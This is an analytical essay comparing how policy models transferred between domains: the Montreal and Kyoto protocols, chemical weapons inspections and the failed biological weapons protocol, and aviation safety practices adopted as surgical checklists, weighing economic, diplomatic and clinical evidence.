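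More than 130 countries ratified Kyoto, but few had to change much. Developing countries had no emissions limits. Russia had to stay at or below its 1990 emissions, and in 1997 it was already about 30% below them because its economy had collapsed. Germany accepted an 8% cut when its emissions had already fallen by 10%, largely because East German industry had declined. The United States, which faced by far the largest real cuts, signed but never ratified.

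Emissions from the industrialised countries as a group fell by 5.9% between 1990 and 2003, but Sunstein's figures show that most of the large reductions came from economic distress in central and eastern Europe, while US emissions rose by 15.8% from 1990 to 2004. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but Barrett found that they had risen by 32% by 2004.

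### What the treaties were worth to the United States

Sunstein argues that the outcomes differed because the United States expected to gain enormously from Montreal and to lose from Kyoto. His table for Montreal uses the EPA's figures from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars. His table for Kyoto uses estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in billions of 1990 dollars.

| For the United States | Benefits | Costs | Net |
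|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, made alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, made alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these numbers, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. There was little temptation to cheat, and the treaty served to add other countries' cuts to those the United States already had reason to make. Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, the United States would have paid $27 for each dollar of benefit.

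The estimates are rough. The EPA's total depends on its forecast that, without controls, skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165. Sunstein also gives a worldwide estimate, based on a Canadian study that stops at 2060, which puts Montreal's benefits at less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits a hundredfold, the treaty would still have paid for itself. Nordhaus and Boyer's lowest cost estimate for Kyoto, which assumes that countries could trade emission permits worldwide, was $91 billion, still far more than $12 billion.

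Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, but Kyoto's benefits are much lower, partly because they expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The table therefore does not show that the costs of a stronger agreement would have exceeded its benefits, and Sunstein thinks a well-designed one would be in the world's interest.

Sunstein acknowledges that few senators will have studied such tables, but a general sense of the costs could still affect their votes. In 1987, a study by President Reagan's economic advisers settled a dispute inside the administration by finding that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than CFC controls would cost. The Senate voted 80 to 2 that year for aggressive action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or that set no limits for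 developing countries in the same period.

Magraw (2008) argued that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion. This seems right, and helps explain the costs in the table. Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, puts the value of CFC production at $2.2 billion in 1987 and the revenue of the oil and gas sector at $2.5 trillion in 2019. She adds that the main CFC producers could make more money from the replacements, whereas fossil fuels are the oil companies' whole business.

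### Why trade measures worked for CFCs

Barrett, an economist, gives more weight to enforcement than Sunstein does. A treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and still require large cuts, and solving one of these problems often makes another worse. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for instance, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they could count more of the carbon their forests absorbed. This concession kept both countries in the treaty but reduced the cuts it required.

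Countries also worry about leakage, in which limits in one country push production and its emissions to another. Montreal's trade ban addressed this because a manufacturer gains much less by moving abroad if members refuse to buy CFCs from outside. Members therefore had a selfish reason to carry out the threat of a ban, which made it believable. At the time of Barrett's article, nobody had needed to carry it out.

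The negotiators had also planned to ban goods made using CFCs, even if the finished goods contained none. Experts decided that this was impractical and the parties never adopted it, but the other bans were enough.

A climate treaty would need to ban imports based on how they were made, which the Montreal Protocol could do without. Customs officers can check an imported refrigerator for CFCs, but a steel beam doesn't contain the carbon dioxide emitted when it was made. Two identical products from the same country can also differ greatly in the emissions from making them, depending on where the factories got their electricity. Governments could instead threaten broad sanctions against any country that refused to join. Barrett doubts that this would work, because severe threats are harder to believe and countries that thought the treaty unfair might start a trade war.

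The penalty that Kyoto's negotiators agreed on in 2001 was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But it could insist on a generous limit for the next period before agreeing to take part, or miss the target again and carry the penalty forward. The penalty was also not legally binding, because making it binding required an amendment that the parties had not adopted.

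So the trade ban depended on the pollutant being a traded good or contained in one, which is not true of carbon dioxide from a power station.

### Was the borrowing to blame?

The political scientist David Victor argues in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that climate diplomacy failed partly because diplomats used the wrong models. In *The New Politics of Climate Change*, a 2010 preview of the book, he traces their methods to earlier environmental problems. They wanted participation by every country, legally binding promises, and emission targets with dates. He thinks all three were mistakes for global warming.

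His case starts with the fact that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a century or more, so just stopping the build-up would mean cutting world emissions by about half. Nearly all of those cuts have to come from the energy system, and no government knows how fast it can replace its own. A government can promise to pass a law or fund a technology, but the resulting emissions depend on things it doesn't control. If it has to make a binding promise about total emissions, it will promise something easy. A government that wanted to phase out CFCs knew much better what it could deliver.

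Victor would rather copy trade diplomacy. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which later became the World Trade Organization, began with modest deals and expanded them over decades. He would start with the dozen or so big emitters (counting the European Union as one) that account for 77% of carbon dioxide emissions. Each would say what it was willing to do anyway and what more it would do if the others did the same.

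This replaces one analogy with another, and Barrett had already pointed out that trade retaliation, unlike climate retaliation, can hurt only the offender. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush backed down. A country that fails to cut its emissions harms everyone, and the others can't withhold a stable climate from it alone. Victor answers that they could exclude it from trade in emission permits. But if the offender sells many permits, excluding it raises the price for countries that have done nothing wrong, and Barrett expects those countries to object.

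Sunstein blames Kyoto's failure on domestic politics rather than a bad analogy, since no American president could have got the treaty through the Senate. But senators objected to the cost, which was high because an economy depends on fossil fuels far more than it ever depended on spray cans. The political explanation therefore rests partly on this difference between the two problems. A closer copy of Montreal would not have satisfied the Senate either, because Montreal also gave developing countries more time, and the Senate wanted their limits to apply in the same period as those of developed countries.

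Another reply is that the negotiators designed Kyoto badly. Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, complains that they agreed on targets first, then on ways to meet them cheaply, and only later worried about whether anyone would join or comply. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* suggests that strong enforcement could have made a broad and ambitious agreement possible. If so, the negotiators copied too little of the Montreal Protocol. I find this persuasive about the permanent cuts and the limits for developing countries, which they could at least have attempted, but less so about the trade ban, given Barrett's own doubts.

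The Paris Agreement of 2015 partly tested Victor's advice. It let countries set their own pledges and did not make them strictly binding, which is close to what he recommended, although it still included every country. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, called the agreement promising. *Do Montreal! A Review Article* (2023) judged that neither the Kyoto nor the Paris approach had gained enough traction. This suggests that the choice of model was only part of the problem and that the cost of replacing fossil fuels would have held back any treaty.

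Victor himself returns to the ozone treaty in *Fixing the Climate* (2022), the book the article reviews. He and his coauthor Sabel attribute Montreal's success to experimentation by firms and regulators, who tried new technologies, learned which worked and spread the results. They recommend the same approach for climate. Battistoni replies that it worked for ozone because CFC makers stood to profit, and that oil companies have no such reason to cooperate.

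### The part of the problem that fitted

In his 2008 article, Barrett proposed separate climate agreements for different gases and industries. Economists had praised the Kyoto Protocol for putting several gases in a single basket, because countries could make the cheapest cuts first, whichever gas they came from. Barrett objected that a single treaty can be enforced only as well as the part that is hardest to enforce. He suggested that an agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol could have dealt better with three kinds of industrial gas that were in Kyoto's basket. One was hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), some of which had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

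Kyoto's handling of HFCs had gone badly. Some refrigerant factories also produced an HFC as waste, and they could earn credits under the Clean Development Mechanism for destroying it. Barrett cites the legal scholar Michael Wara's finding that these factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant so they would have more waste to destroy. Wara estimated that paying for the cuts directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

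The ozone treaty also slowed global warming, almost by accident, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. Barrett reports a 2007 study which found that the treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to add HFCs to the treaty. Industrialised countries had to start limiting them in 2019 and must cut them by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut them by 80%. A smaller group, which includes India and several Gulf states, starts in 2028 and finishes in 2047. China and India had refused any limits under Kyoto, but the Kigali schedule covers both.

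HFCs share most of the support factors that helped with CFCs. They are manufactured chemicals, so governments can count what factories make and what crosses the border. They go into many of the same products, and replacing them didn't require redesigning power grids. The countries that had to give them up already had a treaty, a fund and two decades of practice at replacing one refrigerant with another.

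The Kigali Amendment came into force in January 2019. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) records 169 ratifications as of 7 November 2025, and the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Malta joins global effort against climate change* reports that on 19 December Malta became the 172nd country to ratify.

The climate results are still mostly projections. In a briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, UNEP estimates that without the amendment, HFC emissions would have almost tripled, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It expects the schedule to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes in total by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. That is many times what Nordhaus and Boyer expected from Kyoto, although the two estimates come from different models and Kyoto's cuts were meant to be only a first step. Carbon dioxide remains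 the main cause of warming, and the amendment does not directly limit it.

IIR's *Looking back on 2025* lists Saudi Arabia among that year's new parties to the Kigali Amendment. In Victor's account of the Paris talks, Saudi Arabia led the oil exporters who seemed keen to make the Paris Agreement as ineffective as possible. It can accept limits on refrigerants without selling less oil.

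## From chemical weapons inspection to biological weapons

The ozone treaty works partly because officials can count manufactured chemicals as they leave factories and cross borders. Inspectors who enforce the chemical weapons ban rely on similar counts. In the 1990s, diplomats tried to apply the inspectors' methods to biological weapons, but in July 2001 the United States rejected the resulting draft agreement, largely because it considered biology too different from chemistry.

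### How inspectors check the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to destroy any chemical weapons they have and never to make more. The second promise is hard to verify because many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The treaty bans every toxic chemical that lacks a permitted purpose, but for monitoring it lists particular chemicals in three schedules. According to UK government guidance (2016), the schedules are roughly based on how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics.

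Governments declare the sites that make or handle more than a set amount of these chemicals each year. They send the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit some of the larger sites. *Thresholds*, from India's national authority (NACWC), explains that inspectors can usually visit a site only if it exceeds ten times the declaration threshold. The site numbers below come from the OPCW's plans for 2000.

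| Type of site | Inspectable above (per year) | Inspectable sites | Inspections planned for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | 35 | 25 |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 178 | 67 |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 429 | 34 |
| Other organic chemical plants | 200 tonnes | 5,500 | 6 |

A routine inspection normally lasts up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant or other chemical production facility. Inspectors compare what they find with what the government declared. They can send samples to a network of outside laboratories, which, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), must pass regular proficiency tests.

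Members can also request a challenge inspection, which the American Chemical Society describes as a short-notice visit to any location in another member state that they suspect of cheating. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, even though combatants used chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war.

Donald Mahley, the American ambassador who announced the rejection of the biological protocol, argued that the chemical weapons inspection system would fail for biology because it depends on conditions that hold for chemical plants. In his account, making the ingredients for chemical weapons is economical only at a limited number of plants, and these need recognisable equipment because many of the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. If inspectors learn of such a plant and nobody has declared it, that alone is suspicious.

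### The draft protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and four other states have a veto. In 1986 and 1991 the members added voluntary reports on some of their biological activities, but many governments sent incomplete reports or none.

Revelations about secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes increased support for something stronger. The United States had blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought international verification of the ban was unachievable. President Clinton's administration shared that doubt but concluded that more openness could still deter violations, and talks on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a compromise text of 218 pages with four main steps:

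- Governments would have to declare the facilities and activities most relevant to the treaty, including biodefence programmes.
- Inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared facilities. The draft called these "transparency visits".
- If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, other members could ask for clarification by letter, then at a meeting, and finally through a visit.
- A member could request an investigation of a suspect facility, an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease. This was the counterpart of a challenge inspection.

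By the time Mahley spoke on 25 July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had supported using Toth's text as the basis for a deal. He called the comparison with the chemical treaty "seriously flawed" (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He said the protocol would not help verify compliance, would do little to deter cheating, and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The United States would not accept the text "even with changes".

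### What each difference defeats

Mahley's objections, and those of other critics, rest on four differences between chemical and biological weapons. Each is real, but they affect different steps.

Organisms multiply, so a weapons programme can start with very little. Ward (2004), deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, gives the fullest form of this argument in *The BWC Protocol*. He writes that a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that a state need not keep a stockpile because it could grow what it needed after deciding to attack. Accounting by quantity therefore fails, because no threshold in grams or tonnes separates a harmless collection of cultures from a dangerous one. Russia proposed permitted amounts of each pathogen, which Ward thought would create legal "safe harbors" for weapons work. But governments can still declare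 what a facility is for and what work is done there, and investigators can respond to an attack however small the original culture was.

Biological equipment is dual-use. Mahley acknowledged that chemical equipment is too, but he thought the problem was much worse in biology, because almost any site that does biological work of any size could switch to weapons. He estimated that the United States had thousands or tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites, and the number kept changing. This makes a complete inventory unworkable, and an undeclared biology laboratory doesn't look suspicious the way an undeclared chemical plant of the right type does. Routine visits are also less useful, since an inspector can't easily tell from the equipment whether a site makes vaccines or weapons.

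The most detailed reply to Mahley, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), came from Pearson, Dando and Sims, three British academics who had followed the talks closely. They argued that the draft never required a complete inventory. National surveys during the talks had found that Canada would need to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Mahley was counting every site that somebody could misuse, while the surveys counted the sites that seemed most relevant. The chemical inventory isn't complete either, because it leaves out plants that could make a listed chemical but don't.

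If the list of declared sites is short, a government can hide a weapons programme at a site that is not on it, and visits to the declared sites would not reveal the programme. Clarification requests and investigations avoid this problem because they start from a specific suspicion and can concern undeclared sites.

Unlike nerve agents, pathogens occur in nature. If inspectors find nerve agent in a sample, the government has to explain it, but anthrax bacteria may have an innocent source. In 1979 people fell ill with anthrax near a secret Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Russian delegates repeated this explanation during the protocol talks, although President Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 to offensive biological work there. Natural occurrence therefore makes samples weaker evidence and outbreak investigations harder to interpret, but it doesn't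 affect declarations. Even Mahley wanted to keep outbreak investigations. He said the effects of a weapons programme were among the "less ambiguous" kinds of evidence, though still not unambiguous.

A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had considered disease reporting as an alternative to the protocol. Pearson and his colleagues saw a danger in making such reports compulsory and using them to look for treaty violations. Countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization because they trust it not to penalise them, and some might stop if a report could lead to an accusation.

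The last difference concerns secrets. Mahley warned that a visitor could learn a company's capacity, and from that its likely profits, or copy the layout of an efficient production line. Biodefence laboratories also had military secrets. Mahley thought, too, that visits would find nothing useful at a guilty site. These objections are compatible, because a competitor can learn a great deal from a production line's layout even if an inspector can learn nothing from it about the owner's intentions. Secrecy limits how intrusive routine visits can be. It is much less of a problem for declarations that leave out confidential details, or for investigations, which would be rare.

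Secrecy is also the weakest of the four disanalogies. Chemical companies have secrets too, and critics of the chemical treaty had predicted the same harm from routine inspections, but Pearson and colleagues reported that experience had proved this wrong. The biodefence part of the objection came from a difference between countries, because the United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any participant. Its negotiators had already secured lighter rules for smaller biodefence facilities. Mahley then complained that exclusions of this kind would let a cheating country hide significant work in facilities it didn't have to declare.

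### The standard for comparison

Pearson and his colleagues replied, more basically, that Mahley had judged the protocol by the wrong standard. Mahley said a central aim was "to uncover illicit activity", but the negotiators' mandate, which the United States had agreed to in 1994, was only to strengthen the convention and improve how countries carried it out. On this view, the protocol was supposed to make governments more open, give them a way to settle doubts about each other, and make cheating riskier. It did not have to catch every cheat. It should be compared with the existing convention, under which governments had only patchy voluntary reports, press stories and their own intelligence.

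The chemical treaty does not meet Mahley's standard either. The UK government describes its inspections as a way to build confidence and deter violations, and in 2000 the OPCW planned to inspect only about 8% of Schedule 3 sites. If members of the biological protocol had declared a total of 2,500 facilities, inspectors would have visited about 3.6% each year. Pearson and colleagues point out that this is far better than the 0.1% planned for other organic chemical plants. The comparison slightly favors the protocol, because 2000 was the first year the OPCW could inspect those plants.

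The protocol didn't need to detect every violation, but deterrence requires some chance of detection. At 3.6% a year, the average declared facility would receive a random visit about once every 28 years, and a secret facility would never receive one. A government planning to cheat would have little to fear from these visits and more to fear from an investigation prompted by a defector, an intelligence report or an outbreak. Pearson and colleagues seem to agree, since they give only investigations the top rating, "high", in their own table of how well each measure deters cheating.

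Openness has some value even without deterrence. The three authors cite historical research suggesting that before 1945 some states started biological weapons programmes because they misjudged what their rivals were doing. Honest declarations could prevent that kind of mistake even if inspectors never caught anyone.

### Reason or justification?

Critics who reject a borrowed strategy because the two cases differ should still support the parts that the difference does not undermine. Ward describes a faction in the US government that did this. It regarded the chemical treaty as "a false analogy" for biology, but wanted a much smaller protocol with limited declarations, a modest organisation and strong powers to investigate suspected violations. These are roughly the steps that the four differences leave intact.

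In July 2001 the United States went further than that faction and rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol, the Acronym Institute reported. Mahley promised "other ideas and different approaches" but did not describe any. His points about biology are strong arguments against complete inventories and quantity limits, but the draft protocol did not depend on either. They are much weaker arguments against investigations, which the United States rejected along with the rest of the protocol.

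The history also suggests that the differences between chemical and biological weapons did not by themselves decide the protocol's fate. Organisms multiplied just as readily in 1994, but Mahley still told a conference of the treaty's members that the protocol's measures should be mandatory and legally binding. He also recommended facility visits as part of "a solid foundation for the verification regime". In 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001, two weeks before the rejection, Mahley appeared at a congressional hearing alongside James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador. According to USINFO (2001), Leonard testified that completing the protocol would make the country safer despite its clear imperfections.

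The objections may still have been sincere. American officials had made the central objection in 1991, before the talks began, and Ward reports that the two factions fought over policy from 1995 to 2000. Some officials had probably believed all along that the ban was unverifiable, and the change of administration in January 2001 may have let them prevail. Mahley also had reasons that had little to do with biology. He doubted that the Senate would ratify the text even if it had merit, and he objected to some countries' demands that the protocol end national export controls.

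Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks from the text, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. Iran said there would be no protocol unless it got its way on export controls. The talks required consensus, so any of these countries could have blocked a deal. The wide support for Toth's text is weaker evidence that a deal was possible than it seems, because some delegates suspected that others had endorsed it only to "score cheap points" before an expected American refusal.

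Ward had worked for the government he was defending, but the positions he describes may also have stood in the way of the smaller protocol his colleagues wanted. That protocol would have relied mainly on investigations, the part that Russia, China and Pakistan most wanted to weaken. So the United States may not have given up an agreement it could have had. Even so, it used the four differences to justify having no protocol, when they justified only a narrower one.

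### The second attempt

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification, and it too decides by consensus.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that ...". Russia called the idea "brilliant". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening, whatever they thought of the technology. He noted that experts disagreed about how useful AI would be for verification but that none expected it to solve the problem alone.

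Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* found that the US government had published no plan and submitted no working paper to the meetings in Geneva that December. American officials did hold a lunchtime event there on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI.

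Most of DiNanno's suggestions would help with steps that the four differences don't affect. Software that compares a country's declarations with its publications and purchases might flag a facility missing from the declarations, which could prompt a request for clarification. It would help less with the dual-use problem, because the same purchases can serve a vaccine or weapons programme.

The working group has moved slowly. It failed to adopt its final report in December 2025, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting the following week. Delegates made more progress at the group's ninth session in August 2026, and by the end they had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without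 a final agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Export controls, which had also divided negotiators in 2001, were among the hardest disputes remaining in August, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group scheduled its last five working days for 7–11 December 2026. The draft report would not create any inspections, but it would set up two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recorded that delegates were still arguing over whether any arrangements discussed there could be legally binding, and that the United States was among those raising the question.

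## From aviation safety to hospitals

The safety practices that medicine borrowed from aviation are much easier to judge than a biological weapons treaty, because hospitals can count the patients who die after surgery, while nobody can count the weapons programmes that an inspection system would have prevented. However, a failed operation harms one person and is not a catastrophe.

Medicine was first compared with aviation to show the scale of deaths from medical errors. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that these errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, recall the famous comparison with three full jumbo jets crashing every other day. At 400 seats a jet, that would be more than 200,000 deaths a year, over twice the institute's highest estimate. Reformers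 later copied airline practices, including the checklist and the confidential incident report.

### How the tools work in aviation

American military pilots adopted checklists after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. A checklist guards against this sort of mistake, in which experts leave out a step they know well. On an airliner, one pilot typically reads an item aloud and the other checks the switch or instrument and answers. Standard equipment helps, because one list fits every aircraft of a type. Pilots also train with the lists, and they have a personal reason to follow them, because skipping an item can endanger their own lives.

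Incident reporting is supposed to reveal hazards before they kill anyone. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. Those pilots told their company, which had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

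The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975, but it achieved little. Pilots had to confess to the agency that could punish them. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over running the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA still pays for it and offers protection to people who use it.

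According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The staff, who include experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, may phone the reporter for details. If they find a hazard, they send a warning without names to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to a warning by promising to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and eventually destroys the original.

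The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentionally breaking a rule if they report it to NASA within ten days. This protection excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. It also excludes crimes and accidents, and NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. A rule described in the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* bars officials from using any other report in disciplinary action. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents.

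Pilots seem to trust the arrangement. The programme's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that NASA had received a million reports without once breaching a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. But nobody knows how much checklists or ASRS contributed to aviation's safety record, because airlines never ran a trial in which some crews flew without checklists, and aircraft, navigation and training improved as ASRS developed.

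### Three studies of the surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) produced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team stops three times to go through it aloud: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are physical checks, such as counting the sponges. Others get people talking. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose.

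In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. They recorded results for several months, introduced the checklist, and recorded results again. The death rate fell by almost half.

Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national checklist programmes when the study's results appeared, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). The study's senior author, Atul Gawande, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists elsewhere.

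In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after. Among more than 200,000 operations, it found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

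A Norwegian trial, reported in 2015 in Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues' *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design. The researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every specialty eventually gets the checklist, and those still waiting serve as a comparison. This helps to separate the checklist's effect from a general trend.

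| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 2 hospitals in Norway |
| Design | Before and after | Before and after | Random order of introduction |
| Cases without checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Cases after its introduction | 3,955 | 106,370 | 3,083 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |
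| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 19.9% to 12.4% |

In Norway, the complication rate was lower still, at 11.5%, in operations where staff completed all three parts of the checklist. Patients also went home almost a day earlier on average.

### Why the results differ

Ontario's patients were at lower risk. About 61% of them had day surgery, and a fifth of the procedures were on eyes, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But this can't be the whole explanation. Among Ontario's emergency patients, whose death rate was 4.5%, deaths fell by about 9%, the same as in the province overall, and neither fall was significant. In the four rich-country hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell by a third, though this was not significant either. Adjusting for the mix of patients, as the transport formula does, would not have predicted Ontario's result,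 because similar patients seem to have benefited less in Ontario.

One possible reason is that Ontario's hospitals were already doing more of what the checklist asks for. Haynes and colleagues found the largest improvement at a hospital in a poorer country, where complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Nearly all of this was a drop in wound infections. Before the checklist, staff there gave antibiotics at the right time to 30% of the patients who needed them, and afterwards to 96%. The checklist can't have that effect in a hospital that already gets the timing right. The improvement also depended on the hospital having antibiotics to give, as all eight hospitals in the study did.

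Staff at another hospital in the study, in a rich country, were already carrying out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change. Yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, which is harder to explain. The new team briefings may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal ones before. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were counting complications, although the results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room.

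Preparation differed too. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader and management support. The researchers showed each leader where that hospital's care was falling short, and local teams then trained the staff. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require team training. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original study, the studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list.

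A hospital can also adopt a checklist only on paper. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted this in an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) reported his doubt. In the Norwegian trial, staff recorded completing the whole list in only 73% of operations, yet complications fell much further than in Ontario. Once the government publishes a compliance figure, a hospital has a reason to tick the boxes whether or not staff have stopped to talk through the list.

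Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. Deaths fell sharply among those patients but not among the rest. Staff may be most likely to skip the checklist when a patient is close to death, and Urbach and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection explains much of the difference. The comparison may therefore overstate the benefit of completing the checklist.

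The studies' size and how their hospitals were selected explain more of the gap between the two largest results than study design does. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, so they cannot separate its effect from an improvement already under way. Since surgery tends to get safer over time, this weakness should have made the checklist look better in Ontario. The halving of deaths in 2009 was a drop from roughly 56 deaths to 32, in hospitals whose managers had agreed to take part. The Ontario study covered nearly every hospital in the province.

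The study's result is still compatible with a modest benefit. The margin of error for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the checklist caused the small observed fall in deaths, it prevented about 64 in three months, which would easily justify using it. The margin for complications is narrower and makes an improvement of more than 10% unlikely.

The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist can work in a well-funded health system, but it has problems. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises it for leaving out the quarter of operations in which staff did not complete the checklist. Haugen and colleagues also report the figure with those operations included, which is the 12.4% in the table, so this matters less than it seems. The reviewers' more serious complaint is that the two groups were quite different,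 with orthopaedic operations making up 33% of the cases without the checklist and 55% of those with it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and the effect remained, but with only five specialties, randomisation could not do much to balance the groups.

### Later evidence on checklists

Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2018), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, pooled 11 studies covering about 453,000 patients. The odds of dying were 25% lower with the checklist and the odds of complications 27% lower, but the results varied widely between studies. In their own data, from 497 hospitals in 27 countries, patients whose teams used the checklist had half the odds of dying but just as many complications. If the checklist saves lives by preventing complications, these patients should have had fewer of them. Hospitals that use checklists may be better at saving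 patients once something has gone wrong, and Abbott and colleagues accept that their result could reflect better care in general.

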